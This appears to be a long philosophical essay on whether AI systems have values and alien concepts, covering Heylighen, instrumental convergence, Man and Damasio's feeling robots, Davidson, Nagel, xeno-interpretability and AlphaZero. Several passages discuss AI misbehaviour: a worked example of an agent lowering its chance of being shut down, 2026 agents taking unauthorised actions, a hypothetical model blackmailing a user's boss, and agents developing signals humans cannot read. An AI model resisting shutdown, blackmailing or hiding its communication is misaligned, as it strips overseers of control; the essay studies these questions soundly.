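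### Heylighen on language models

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), Francis Heylighen, who works on cybernetics at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, applies these ideas to present AI systems and argues that language models have no motive to dominate or exterminate people. He starts from the fact that organisms must maintain themselves and that natural selection has removed those that did so badly. The survivors have internal mechanisms that reject a harmful action before it kills them. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry before the berry can poison it. Heylighen follows the psychologist Donald Campbell in calling these mechanisms vicarious selectors, because they stand in for natural selection. He thinks an organism's values consist of many such mechanisms, including pain, fear, attachment and, in people, social norms.

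Language models have no such history, and they do not maintain themselves. Data centre staff and equipment supply the electricity and remove the heat. If the power failed, the model would stop and do nothing to restore it. A model's goals come from its users' prompts, so Heylighen calls it "allotelic", meaning that it works toward ends set by others. He thinks animals evolved a drive for dominance because they had to compete for resources, whereas people select AI systems for being useful. He therefore expects models to flatter their users rather than fight them. Flattery is dangerous too, since chatbots have encouraged some users in their delusions.

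Heylighen grants that language models have values of a kind, which they learn from human writing because it expresses its authors' values as well as their knowledge. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will probably add "morally wrong" or "evil", and almost never "OK". He calls these learned values acquired preferences and contrasts them with the inherent values of living things.

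This contrast concerns where values come from. Heylighen defines values as systematic preferences, which includes acquired ones. His theory also suggests that a value can still guide behavior without the need that produced it. People's taste for sugar evolved when calories were scarce, and it remains strong in people who already eat too much. Heylighen describes reinforcement learning, in which a system becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, as a form of vicarious selection. If so, training could give lasting preferences to a machine that has never needed anything.

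Being useful to others also does not prevent a system from having aims of its own. Maturana and Varela pointed out that an autopoietic system can be a component of a larger machine without losing its own organisation. A donkey that turns a mill, for example, works for the miller but still wants to eat. The fact that people select models for usefulness is therefore not enough to support Heylighen's argument. He also needs his claim that models have nothing of their own to maintain, which is much more secure for present language models.

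Heylighen's claim that models have no desire for power is in tension with his claim that they absorb human values from text. He says published writing mostly condemns crime, because authors want their readers to approve. But he also observes that history is full of wars, coups and poisonings, and people have written about these at length. If a model can pick up kindness from text, it could presumably pick up ambition and the wish to survive too. Heylighen might answer that the ambition would be imitation, with no drive behind it. But then the kindness would also be imitation, and he relies on the kindness to keep models from suggesting harmful plans.

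Heylighen also argues that nothing can matter to a language model the way events matter to a person. A model may write that a question makes it anxious, but its weights stay the same, and the only trace of the anxiety is in the record of the conversation. This is a good reason to doubt that models have moods that outlast a conversation, but a weaker reason to deny that they feel anything during one, since a patient with severe amnesia can be in pain and not remember it an hour later. Heylighen's main reason for denying feeling is that a model has no self-maintaining process for a prompt to help or disturb, so his case depends on the same link between value and life that Weber and Varela proposed.

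### Selection without metabolism

Heylighen makes an exception for AI agents that can copy themselves. If the copies varied, those that spread best would become more common, whether or not they were useful to people. They might compete with people for electricity. He compares them to computer viruses, but thinks they could be much more dangerous because they would be intelligent and able to adapt.

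This exception is sensible, but it weakens the claim that values require life. A program that copies itself from one computer to another does not make its own parts in Maturana and Varela's sense, because the computers carry out the copying and people built the computers. It has no metabolism and would be no more fragile than any other file. Heylighen still thinks that such programs could evolve intrinsic values that conflict with ours. If he is right, selection for survival is enough to produce self-centred values, and life matters mainly because living things were the first to be selected this way.

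The same reasoning leaves his reassurance about present models partly intact. Developers choose which models to train further and which to abandon, mostly by how well the models serve customers. A model that pleased its users would be more likely to survive this process than one that tried to preserve itself. But selecting for usefulness may also favour models that pursue difficult goals persistently, and such persistence can lead to some of the same behaviour as a wish to survive.

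### What is relevant to a paperclip factory

Heylighen's second argument does not depend on metabolism. It is directed at Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which treats intelligence and final goals as largely independent. In the best-known illustration, an extremely intelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything, including people, into them. Heylighen thinks the frame problem, by which he means the difficulty of deciding what is relevant among endless possibilities, makes such a machine impossible in practice.

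He gives a calculation for chess. If a player has about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, the number of sequences is

30^60 ≈ 4 × 10^88,

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. A language model has an even larger choice. An answer of 500 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 could take

10,000^500 = 10^2000

forms. No computer could examine them all and choose the best. The same difficulty had led Ashby to propose searching in stages.

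According to Heylighen, animals avoid this difficulty because their values direct their attention. They notice food and danger and ignore most of the background. Language models avoid it because training has made a few continuations of any text probable and nearly all others negligible. In both cases, he argues, values and knowledge developed together and cannot be separated. If engineers removed every value except the goal of making paperclips, the machine could no longer tell what deserved its attention. If they left the learned values in place, it could design an excellent paperclip factory, but it would never propose human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training would make this a plausible next step.

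The argument establishes that an intelligent system needs some way to judge relevance, but not that it needs humane values, because what is relevant depends on the system's goal. A burglar and a fire inspector who walk through the same house will notice different things, and both may be very good at their jobs. Human writing describes what both poisoners and doctors have to pay attention to. As far as the frame problem is concerned, a model that has learned from this writing could use that knowledge to poison people or to treat them.

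Chess is also a poor example for Heylighen's argument. Modern chess programs have the single goal of winning, and the best of them beat every human player without examining anything like 10^88 sequences. They have learned from millions of games which positions tend to lead to a win, so they learn what is relevant from the goal itself. Heylighen grants that computers do well at chess and other well-structured problems, but rightly says that the world at large is far less predictable, and it may be impossible to learn everything there from a single goal. But a designer could first train a model on human text to give it knowledge, and then train it toward a narrow goal. Heylighen plausibly thinks that such training would make the model less flexible and creative, but it could still be dangerous.

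Heylighen uses the frame problem again to argue against instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals would all give a machine reason to seek power, resources and its own survival. To eliminate every obstacle, a paperclip-making machine would first have to list them. His list includes hurricanes, rust, termites, sunspots, nesting birds and every human being, now or in the future. The machine would then need a remedy for each, and the remedies would interfere with one another. For example, replacing wooden beams with metal ones would keep out termites, but the metal might rust. He concludes that no machine could finish this task, however intelligent.

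He is right about that, but a machine could do great harm without listing everything that might go wrong. A shopkeeper can't make such a list either, so she locks her door and keeps some money in the bank, which is useful because she doesn't know what she will need it for. An agent that cannot foresee its obstacles has the same reason to collect means that would help against many of them. The frame problem gives some support to instrumental convergence, at least for resources, because gathering them is easier than foreseeing every obstacle.

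### A reason to keep running

Self-preservation can also serve as a means, even for a machine that has no needs. Suppose that a company gives an AI agent, a system that can carry out a series of actions as well as answer questions, thirty days to translate an archive. Each day there is a 2 per cent chance that someone will shut it down. Its chance of finishing is then

0.98^30 ≈ 0.55.

If the agent could reduce the daily risk to half a per cent, its chance would rise to

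0.995^30 ≈ 0.86.

An agent that always chose whatever made success more likely would try to reduce the risk of being interrupted, although it has no metabolism and need not feel fear. A system that answers one question in ten seconds has little reason to do this, because nobody is likely to interrupt it. Heylighen's description of a model that runs when prompted and then sits idle fits this system much better than it fits the agent.

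The agent's reason for staying switched on still differs from an animal's. That reason lasts only until the translation is done, and the agent would have no reason to prefer itself to a replacement that could finish the archive just as well. An animal that has eaten its fill still wants to live, and would not accept a twin as a substitute. The company could also make "stop when we ask" part of the assignment, though it would then have to make sure the agent gave this instruction enough weight.

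During 2026, AI agents took unauthorised actions while pursuing tasks that people had assigned to them. Heylighen can accept this, because he expects an allotelic system to pursue goals set by others. Such incidents give no evidence that the agents wanted power for themselves. But they weaken the reassurance he takes from the absence of such a desire, since a machine pursuing a goal set by others can still do great harm, as in Wiener's war game.

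Such incidents also cast doubt on his claim that learned values screen out objectionable steps. Heylighen himself allows for exceptions when he imagines a model that tries to save a user's job by looking for evidence with which to blackmail the user's boss. Blackmail would be a plausible step toward that goal, despite what the model had learned about ethics. He proposes training models to refuse such steps and having experts test them for weaknesses. He expects these methods to improve but admits they offer no guarantee. This position is reasonable, but it treats harmful instrumental goals as a practical problem to solve, whereas his argument from the frame problem was meant to show that the worst of them are astronomically unlikely.

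### Machines with something to lose

Some researchers agree that values come from need and want to give machines needs for that reason. Researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, the neuroscientists Man and Damasio (2019) objected that this leaves open whose goals they are. They proposed robots with soft, vulnerable bodies that regulate their own internal states, as living bodies do, and have self-preservation as a goal of their own. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* gives the example of a cut in the robot's skin. Embedded sensors would detect the cut so that the robot could start repairing it. Man and Damasio hoped that such signals would work as feelings do in animals, and that the robot's basic values would be "organically discovered, rather than being extrinsically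 designed".

Heylighen doubts that a robotic body would be enough. Most robots consist of hard, inert material and need only electricity, whereas an organism depends on an enormous number of chemical processes that must stay in balance. Soft materials would reduce this difference without removing it, because even a skin that closes its own cuts is made by somebody else.

Man and Damasio later tested a small part of the idea in software with the Google researcher Hartmut Neven. In *Need is All You Need* (2022), they criticised earlier "homeostatic" designs for making a system keep some arbitrary number within limits. They wanted a network whose functioning would depend on the objects it had to recognise. Their network learned to read handwritten digits. Digits from 0 to 4 lowered its learning rate (how strongly it changes its weights after an error), and digits from 5 to 9 raised it. After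 every hundred images, the network could "ingest" the current digit or reject it. To decide, it simulated both choices on the images it had just seen and picked the one that gave more correct answers.

The researchers then made the task unstable by swapping labels, for example by calling every 0 a "nine" and every 9 a "zero". When the labels stayed fixed, an ordinary network with a constant learning rate did slightly better than the "needful" one. When two labels were swapped every hundred images, the ordinary network did little better than guessing, while the "needful" one continued to learn. In training that alternated between stable and unstable periods, the "needful" network raised its learning rate during the unstable periods but was slow to lower it afterwards.

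These results show that a network can benefit from adjusting its learning rate when the world changes quickly. They are weaker evidence for the value of vulnerability. In the algorithm that Man and colleagues outline, the learning rate moves in the direction implied by the network's guess about a digit, even if the guess is wrong. A network that misreads a 3 as an 8 can therefore raise its rate as it would for an 8, but only if its simulation favours the change. The digit mainly determines whether the network considers raising or lowering the rate. The experiment compared this network only with networks whose rates were constant or changed randomly. A network that ran the same simulation with no digits to eat would have been a useful comparison. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not test their network against the standard methods for adjusting a network's learning. They themselves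 chose accuracy as the measure of the network's well-being, much as Ashby chose 45 degrees for his magnets.

If engineers succeeded in building the robot of 2019, it would be more like an animal than any present machine, but its values need not be more like ours. What is good for it would depend on its body. A robot that overheats easily and rusts in damp air might come to value cold, dry rooms that people find unpleasant. It would also want to survive for its own sake. The 2022 paper raises this problem: "Robots optimized for self-preservation — what could possibly go wrong?" Ending the robot's task would not remove its reason for staying on, so it would lack the feature that Heylighen finds reassuring in language models.

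Man and Damasio's answer was to give such a robot two rules, "feel good" and "feel empathy". They argued that an unbreakable link between its feelings and those of others would make it behave ethically. A robot might not discover this link for itself. If it depended on people for repairs, it would have a reason to treat them well, as McCulloch's chess machines had a reason to keep their opponents playing, but that reason would weaken as it learned to repair itself. The designers would therefore have to build the link in, so the robot's most important value would be one they had chosen for it. They would also have to choose it carefully, because a robot that feels bad whenever the people around it are unhappy could feel better either by helping them or by moving away from them.

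## Whether a machine could think in concepts humans lack

Suppose engineers built the soft robot that Man and Damasio proposed, and its body rusted in damp air and overheated easily. It might sort rooms by a combination of temperature and humidity that no human language has a word for. People could learn to do the same with a thermometer, a hygrometer and a formula. Those who expect machines to have alien concepts often make a stronger claim, that a machine might think in concepts no human could learn.

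People can lack a concept for several reasons. One is that nobody has formed it yet. In 1900 no physicist had the concept of simultaneity that Albert Einstein introduced in 1905, in which two events can be simultaneous for one observer but not for another. Students now learn it in a few lessons. Other concepts, such as a chess master's sense of a weak position, take years to learn. Some may be permanently out of reach, as calculus is for a dog. A reviewer of Thomas Nagel's *The View from Nowhere* in The New York Review of Books made this comparison and suggested that people might be just as unable to grasp the concepts of a more advanced physics.

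These cases are hard to tell apart in practice. If nobody understands a distinction that a machine makes, people may not have tried for long enough, or they may be unable to understand it at all.

### Davidson's argument

The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought that nobody could have grounds for calling another thinker's concepts radically different from ours. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, was answering claims about human cultures and past science. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, for example, had claimed that the Hopi language contains a metaphysics so alien that nobody can match it up with English. Davidson pointed out that Whorf used English to explain what the Hopi sentences meant. But his argument does not depend on the speakers' being human, so it applies to machines too. It has four premises:

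- Thinkers have different conceptual schemes only if nobody can translate the language of one into the language of the other.
- To count a creature's sounds or marks as language, an interpreter has to credit it with many finely distinguished beliefs and intentions.
- An interpreter cannot credit it with such beliefs without translating what it says.
- To translate what it says, the interpreter has to assume that it is right about most things, by the interpreter's own standards.

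If these claims are true, any creature that people can interpret shares most of their beliefs, and so most of their concepts. If nobody can interpret a creature, there are no grounds for saying that it has a language, or the kind of thoughts that need one. So nobody could discover a thinker with a radically different set of concepts.

Davidson illustrated the premises about belief with a man who asserts that perseverance keeps honour bright. To assert this, the man must intend to present himself as believing it. It is hard to see how anyone could justify attributing that belief to a creature whose words nobody could translate.

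Davidson supported the premise about agreement with an example from sailing. Ketches and yawls both have a tall mast and a shorter one behind it, but differ in where the shorter one stands. As a ketch sails past, your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have misjudged the boat, or he may use the word "yawl" for what you call a ketch. If his eyesight is good and nothing blocks his view, he probably uses the word differently. You reach this conclusion by assuming that he sees what is there. An interpreter of an unknown language can begin only with the sentences its speakers accept as true. Unless she assumes the speakers are mostly right, she cannot work out what any sentence means or find out where they are wrong. Davidson called this policy charity, though he thought interpreters have no choice about it.

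One might answer the argument with a chain of translators. Perhaps people can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but small losses add up until nobody can put Plutonian into English. Davidson asked how we would know that the Saturnian was translating. He may tell us so, but if what he produces makes no sense to us, we have to wonder whether we have understood his word for "translating". Anyone who relied on one AI system to explain another's untranslatable thoughts would face the same question.

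Davidson also considered a definition that leaves out interpreters. On this definition, a scheme differs from ours if it is largely true but untranslatable. He rejected it because he thought that nobody understands truth, as applied to a language, apart from translation. He relied on a condition from the logician Alfred Tarski. A theory of truth for a language must yield, for every sentence s of that language, a statement of the form

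s is true if and only if p,

where p translates s into the theorist's own language. For example, "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. For an untranslatable language there is nothing to write in place of p.

Davidson's argument does not rule out every difference in concepts. He accepted that translation can fail locally, when enough successful translation surrounds the failure to make it intelligible. He also denied that all speakers share a single scheme, because he thought that claim would make sense only if schemes could differ. His premise that ties concepts to languages is also open to question for machines. A language model gives mostly sensible answers in English, which by Davidson's standard is plenty of evidence that it shares human concepts. But its internal states are not sentences, and his argument does not show that each of them has a translation.

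### Nagel's permanent nine-year-olds

Nagel, an American philosopher, replied in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that Davidson had made reality depend on the human mind. According to *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist*, Nagel was attacking the thesis that, for anything that exists, one of us could conceive that it exists. Here "one of us" means someone whose mental capacities are not much better or worse than Nagel's, which excludes a person whom surgery or drugs had made far more intelligent.

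Nagel's counterexample is a group of people whose minds never develop beyond those of nine-year-olds. They can talk, count and learn a lot about the world, but they will never understand some facts that we can, such as the theory of relativity. Those facts would still hold if the rest of humanity had never existed, even though nobody could then conceive them. If one of these people suspected that some truths lie beyond everyone like him, he would be right, although he could not give an example. Nagel thought that other beings might likewise be able to conceive facts that we cannot. *Nagel on Mind and Consciousness* calls his view radical realism, and adds that we might not now be able to understand future conceptions of the world.

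Davidson could say that this is not a complete failure of translation, since we can translate everything the permanent nine-year-olds say and we share most of their beliefs. That is true, but it exposes a gap in his argument. When Davidson divided failures of translation into complete and partial ones, he added in brackets that he would neglect possible asymmetries. Nagel's example is an asymmetry, because much of what we say can't be translated into their language.

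A machine might stand in the same relation to us. It could understand what people say, answer them in their own terms, and also have thoughts that it could not express in those terms. Its conversation would give people ample reason to call it a thinker, so they could not dismiss its other thoughts for lack of evidence that it thinks. Davidson's argument works against a wholly alien mind, but it does not rule out one that has all our concepts and others we lack.

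Nagel's example shows only that such a mind is possible. Nagel may also underrate what people can do with paper and mathematics. Given enough time, a careful person can follow any program a computer can run, one instruction at a time. But a person could reproduce a machine's steps without having its concepts, just as the permanent nine-year-olds could follow written instructions for a calculation in relativity and get the right answer without understanding relativity.

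### Roden's self-altering agents

The British philosopher David Roden argues that some future minds might be impossible to interpret at all. In *dark posthumanism the weird template* (2016), he counts an agent as posthuman if it can act outside the whole system of human institutions, cultures and techniques. *The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden 2013) connects this idea with Vernor Vinge's prediction of an intelligence explosion led by technology. Roden grants that an agent could be independent of people and still be intelligible to them, as a volcano is, so he needs a further argument that some minds might be uninterpretable. He takes it largely from Davidson.

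Roden, in *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability*, imagines a "hyperplastic" agent, which can make arbitrarily fine changes to any part of its own structure while remaining an agent and keeping this ability. Davidson held that every mental event is also a physical event, but that no strict laws connect mental descriptions with physical ones. If he is right, the agent could not calculate from a planned change in its circuits what it would believe or want afterwards. The vocabulary of belief and desire would therefore not help it plan changes to itself, and Roden concludes that this vocabulary would be useless for interpreting the agent. Another of Davidson's theories seems to rule out an agent that cannot be interpreted in these terms.

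The argument relies on too strict a standard for prediction. No strict law connects drinking three glasses of wine with overconfidence, but people predict the effect well enough. Roden could reply that such rough regularities hold because human brains all have much the same structure, and a hyperplastic agent need not keep any structure for long. But an agent that cannot predict what it will want tomorrow cannot carry out a week-long plan. To get anything done, it would have to keep some of its aims and beliefs unchanged, and an interpreter could start with those. Current language models are also far from hyperplastic, since they do not rewrite their weights while answering a question.

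Roden also finds no limit to how strange posthuman experience might be, according to *posthuman life*, a review of his 2014 book. One objection is that posthumans would act in the same world as we do, so people could understand their view of it even if it differed from ours. Roden answers with "dark phenomenology", features of experience that influence what a creature does but that it cannot identify just by having them. For example, a person may see that two similar shades of green differ when they are side by side, yet be unable to say a minute later which one she is looking at. If experience is partly dark even to the person who has it, sharing a world with another mind does not guarantee that we can understand that mind. This is plausible, but it makes incomprehension a matter of degree, and humans already fail to understand some of their own experience.

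Roden (2011) concludes that public moral frameworks could not be used to weigh values that depend on concepts humans cannot access, but would still require people to weigh them.

### Distinctions without human names

Roden's agents do not exist, but language models do, and researchers can examine their internal states. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, ask whether a language model might already use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They write M for all the distinctions that a particular model represents and uses, and H for the part of M that people can adequately relate to concepts of their own. What is left over is

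X = M − H.

They call the members of X xeno-representations. A model does not necessarily have any just because it outperforms people or has strange goals. A scientific idea that nobody would have thought of does not belong in X if scientists understand it once they hear it. Nor does a concept belong in X just because people lack a word for it. Russian speakers have to choose between *goluboy* for lighter blue and *siniy* for darker blue, while English speakers call both "blue" but can see the difference.

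At each step, a language model holds thousands of numbers, called activations, in each of its layers. Researchers often look for a particular weighted combination of these numbers, called a direction. In one well-known case, they found a direction associated with refusing requests. Removing it made the model refuse much less, and adding it made the model refuse more. The researchers knew where the representation was and what to call it. A concept that humans lack would also have a location and an effect, but nobody could say what it represented.

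Pierucci and colleagues give a hypothetical example. One feature might become active for a deceptive promise, for a musical cadence that avoids the expected chord, for an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and for a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. "Violated expectation" roughly covers all of these, but the model might be using something more exact. They also ask what lies halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. In a space of activations this point exists, since it is just an average:

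½ z(love) + ½ z(Gödel).

As they acknowledge, the existence of such a point proves nothing, because anyone can average two lists of numbers. The point would matter only if the model reliably reached that state and its later computation depended on it.

They also argue that researchers would have missed such representations because most methods begin with a human concept. To train a probe, a small program that reads some property off the activations, researchers need examples already labelled as true or false, polite or rude. To find the direction for a personality trait, they first describe the trait in words. Such methods can find only the concepts researchers already thought to look for.

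This bias toward human concepts is real, but it is not evidence that networks contain any other kind. Some methods partly avoid it. A sparse autoencoder is a network that splits activations into many features, only a few of them active at once, without using human labels, though researchers still tend to judge the results by whether people can name the features. A natural language autoencoder describes activations in ordinary language and then tries to rebuild them from the description alone. What it fails to rebuild might partly be xeno-representations that the description did not capture, but it might also be noise or the result of a poor choice of words. Evidence that separate networks converge on shared representations would not settle the question, because two networks could share a distinction that people lack.

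### The argument from counting

Pierucci and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. Let Z be the set of all internal states that a model could have during its computation. Any property of these states divides Z into those that have it and those that don't, so each property corresponds to a subset of Z. A description, whether in English, mathematics or computer code, is a finite string of symbols, and these strings can all be put in a numbered list, shortest first. If activations can take any real value, Z is infinite. Georg Cantor proved that an infinite set has more subsets than any numbered list can contain, so some properties would then have no description.

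Cantor's method shows why no numbered list of descriptions can cover every set of states. Given an endless series of states z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on, and a list of descriptions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, we can define a new set that includes z₁ exactly when d₁ is not true of z₁, z₂ exactly when d₂ is not true of z₂, and so on. This set differs from the set d₁ describes over whether z₁ is included, from the set d₂ describes over whether z₂ is included, and so on down the list, so none of the descriptions describes it.

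The proof is sound, but it does not concern concepts, since it applies equally to a mercury thermometer, which has none. If the height of the mercury can take any real value, there are sets of heights that no description picks out. The proof also applies to the states of human brains, so it gives no reason to think machines are any stranger than people.

Real networks also have only finitely many states, because computers store numbers with limited precision. A layer with 4,096 activations of 16 bits each has

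N = 2^65,536

possible states, a number with nearly 20,000 digits. There are then 2^N properties, and every one of them has a description, if only a list of the states that have it. Pierucci and colleagues concede this. They say that in a finite network the gap lies between properties with short descriptions and properties with impossibly long ones. Such a gap certainly exists. Since there are fewer than 2^(N−9) strings of at most N − 10 bits, fewer than one property in 500 has a description even ten bits shorter than N.

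But a trained network's distinctions result from its weights and are not drawn at random from these 2^N properties. A model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each fits into a file of 200 gigabytes, or 1.6 × 10^12 bits. That file, together with a short program to run it and a note of where to look in the network, exactly describes any distinction that the network's computation makes. The description is enormous for a human reader but negligible compared with N. The network cannot make a distinction whose shortest description is much longer than this. The counting argument is therefore almost entirely about distinctions that no real model could make.

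The harder problem is whether people can learn the distinctions that a model does make. Developers already have the model's file, but they can't read from it what the model is representing. Some distinctions may have a much shorter description that a person could understand, but Cantor's theorem has no bearing on which ones do. Pierucci and colleagues accept that it is an empirical question whether models have representations beyond human understanding.

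### Locating a representation before understanding it

The more useful part of their paper distinguishes locating a representation from understanding it. Geneticists could locate genes long before they understood what genes were made of or how they worked. By 1913 they had mapped genes to positions on a fruit fly's chromosome and could follow their effects across generations, forty years before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

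Pierucci and colleagues propose to proceed in the same order. Researchers would first look for an internal structure that recurs across many contexts, without asking what it means. They would then change it and see whether the model's behaviour changed. If Z is now the internal variable and Y some measurable result, they want to establish that

P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z)),

where "do" means that the researcher sets the variable instead of just observing it. They would compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size, since almost any large disturbance will alter what a model does. They would also test each result on fresh data, because anyone who searches through enough structures and outcomes will find some striking coincidences. Only then would they try to describe what the structure represents. A good candidate for X would have stable effects while every attempt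 to describe it remained weak or kept changing.

These experiments could find distinctions that nobody yet understands, but they could not show that nobody ever will. Geneticists in 1913 did not know what genes were made of, but the answer was not beyond human understanding.

A puzzling structure may also be a mixture of familiar ones. Networks can store more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions for different features overlap, so a direction that responds to proofs, cadences and quarrels might combine three ordinary features. Pierucci and colleagues would be more confident in a candidate if independent methods recovered a related structure, because that would make such a mixture less likely.

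Pierucci and colleagues have not yet found any xeno-representations, and their catalogue of examples is hypothetical. One entry, a structure that makes words far apart in a text likely to share a letter (the first and the fifteenth might both contain an "a"), does not fit their definition. It would be an odd thing for a model to represent, but people can describe it completely, as they acknowledge. They are also careful about a 2026 incident in which Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, repeatedly wrote that it was working in a simulation despite strong evidence that it had reached the real internet. Anthropic warned against inferring what the model believed from what it wrote. The incident suggests that a model's stated reasoning can be a poor guide to its internal state, but it is not evidence of an alien concept, since "simulation" is a human concept.

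Pierucci and colleagues expect training on human text to produce a large overlap with human concepts, but training models to cooperate with one another might reduce that overlap. They cite experiments in which agents trained on a shared task developed signals that worked almost perfectly but that people could hardly interpret. In another experiment, agents that began with human language drifted away from it when their reward depended only on the task. These results suggest that opaque communication is likely under some kinds of training. But an opaque signal can have an ordinary meaning, as a message in cipher does.

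Machines may also produce results that people can check without understanding. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs. The Clay Mathematics Institute called the problem "apparently settled" but had not finished its formal evaluation. A mathematician could in principle check any single step of a proof in Lean, because its terms all reduce to axioms and rules that people chose, but she could check a million steps and still miss the idea that organises them. Researchers can test whether people can acquire such ideas from a machine, and the best test so far has been in chess.

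### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without data from human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless reports many strong correspondences between the program's internal representations and human chess concepts. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for concepts that AlphaZero had and human players lacked.

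To test whether AlphaZero might have concepts that humans lack, the researchers ran 17,184 positions through its network and counted how many independent directions the activations occupied. In one late layer, positions from AlphaZero's own games occupied 8,269 directions and positions from grandmasters' games occupied 7,857. Greater variety on the board did not explain the difference, because the raw positions from AlphaZero's games occupied slightly fewer directions than those from grandmasters' games (728 compared with 730). The count is only a rough proxy for the number of concepts, because a player might not be able to use an extra direction.

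To extract a concept, Schut and colleagues compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred in a position with continuations that it judged clearly worse. They represented a concept by a vector v, a list of weights for the activations. The vector had to give the preferred line at least as high a score as a worse one at every step:

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻,

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the two lines. For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality. Among the vectors that met these conditions they looked for the simplest, using a measure that favours weights of zero. They concentrated on positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, so that they would find things the program had learned late.

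Most of the resulting vectors were of no use, because they captured familiar ideas or applied to a single position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether a concept could help another player. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the positions for that concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts. They then removed another 27.1 per cent of those remaining, because directions from human games could reconstruct them about as well as directions from AlphaZero's. Of every 1,000 candidates, about

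1,000 × 0.024 × 0.729 ≈ 17

survived.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of these concepts. Each first solved a set of puzzles, then saw AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, without an explanation or a name for the concept. Finally, they solved new puzzles that used the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

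| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Together they improved from 25 to 47 per cent. They did better on eight concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, so that Black would push a pawn to attack it, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened Black's king. A few moves later AlphaZero gave up its queen, conventionally valued at nine points, for a knight and a bishop, together valued at six. White stands better, but would be lost if the pawn were still on its old square. Another puzzle for the same concept involved a slow queen move and an unusual pawn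 sacrifice. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles before studying the concept and two of four afterwards.

Schut and colleagues could explain each of these moves in familiar chess terms, but found it hard to say exactly what the two positions had in common. If the grandmaster learned the concept, he learned it from examples before anyone had defined it. People learn many things this way, such as how to recognise a friend's walk. So the lack of a good verbal description is weak evidence that people cannot acquire the concept, although Pierucci and colleagues treat it as a sign of a xeno-representation.

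The study is small, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. The grandmasters may have improved because the later puzzles were easier, or because they had learned only to look for strange moves, although players at this level already do that. The earlier version of AlphaZero learned more when the researchers trained it on the chosen positions than on random ones from AlphaZero's games. But no second group of grandmasters studied random positions, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the particular concepts.

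Even if the improvement is real, the experiment could not have found a concept beyond human reach. Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that another network could learn, and tried to teach them to some of the world's best players. The five concepts on which nobody improved don't show a limit on what people can learn, because each grandmaster saw only about four puzzles per concept at each stage. The results suggest that people lacked some of AlphaZero's concepts only because nobody had formed them yet.

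### Fazi on incommensurability

Beatrice Fazi, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, thinks human and machine abstraction are incommensurable. In *Beyond Human*, Fazi (2020) argues that human ways of representing things no longer constrain deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. She therefore treats the difficulty of explaining such a network as a problem of representation and communication, and rejects comparisons between its "thinking" and human experience.

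The word "incommensurable" comes from Greek mathematics. The side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. In the 1960s, the philosophers Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend borrowed the term for theories that lack a common vocabulary, and Davidson's 1974 paper was partly an attack on this use. The media theorist Shane Denson raised Davidson's objection against Fazi's account of language models. In *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models* (2025), Fazi replied that Davidson had mischaracterised incommensurability. Kuhn later described it as affecting particular groups of related terms, not whole languages, and Feyerabend thought that people could overcome it through practice and immersion. Fazi denies that her view makes truth relative, and maintains that language models construct "a representational world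 within" instead of referring to the world outside.

This local form of incommensurability is compatible with much of what Davidson said, since he also allowed for local failures of translation. The side and diagonal of a square are incommensurable, but we can still tell that the diagonal is longer, and the fraction 99/70 gives the ratio between them to within one part in 10,000. Two ways of thinking might likewise have no exact translation and still allow a good approximation. The grandmasters' training resembles what Feyerabend had in mind, because they worked through examples without any translation.

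Fazi's claim is strongest as a description of how networks represent things. A network may spread its representation of birds over thousands of numbers, and no person learns about birds by memorising those numbers. But this is a difference in procedure, and a person and a network could still draw the same distinction between birds and bats. Their concepts would be incommensurable only if they drew different distinctions and some of the difference remained after practice. One could look for such a case by trying to teach people the concepts that Schut and colleagues threw out because another network could not learn them.

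## How closely present AI systems think like people

AlphaZero learned chess without human games and still formed many human concepts. Language models learn from human writing, so one might expect them to think even more like people. Whether they do depends on what one compares, because a model can match people's results by different steps, or take similar steps with internal states organised differently. The largest recent change has been in results.

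### Games without instructions

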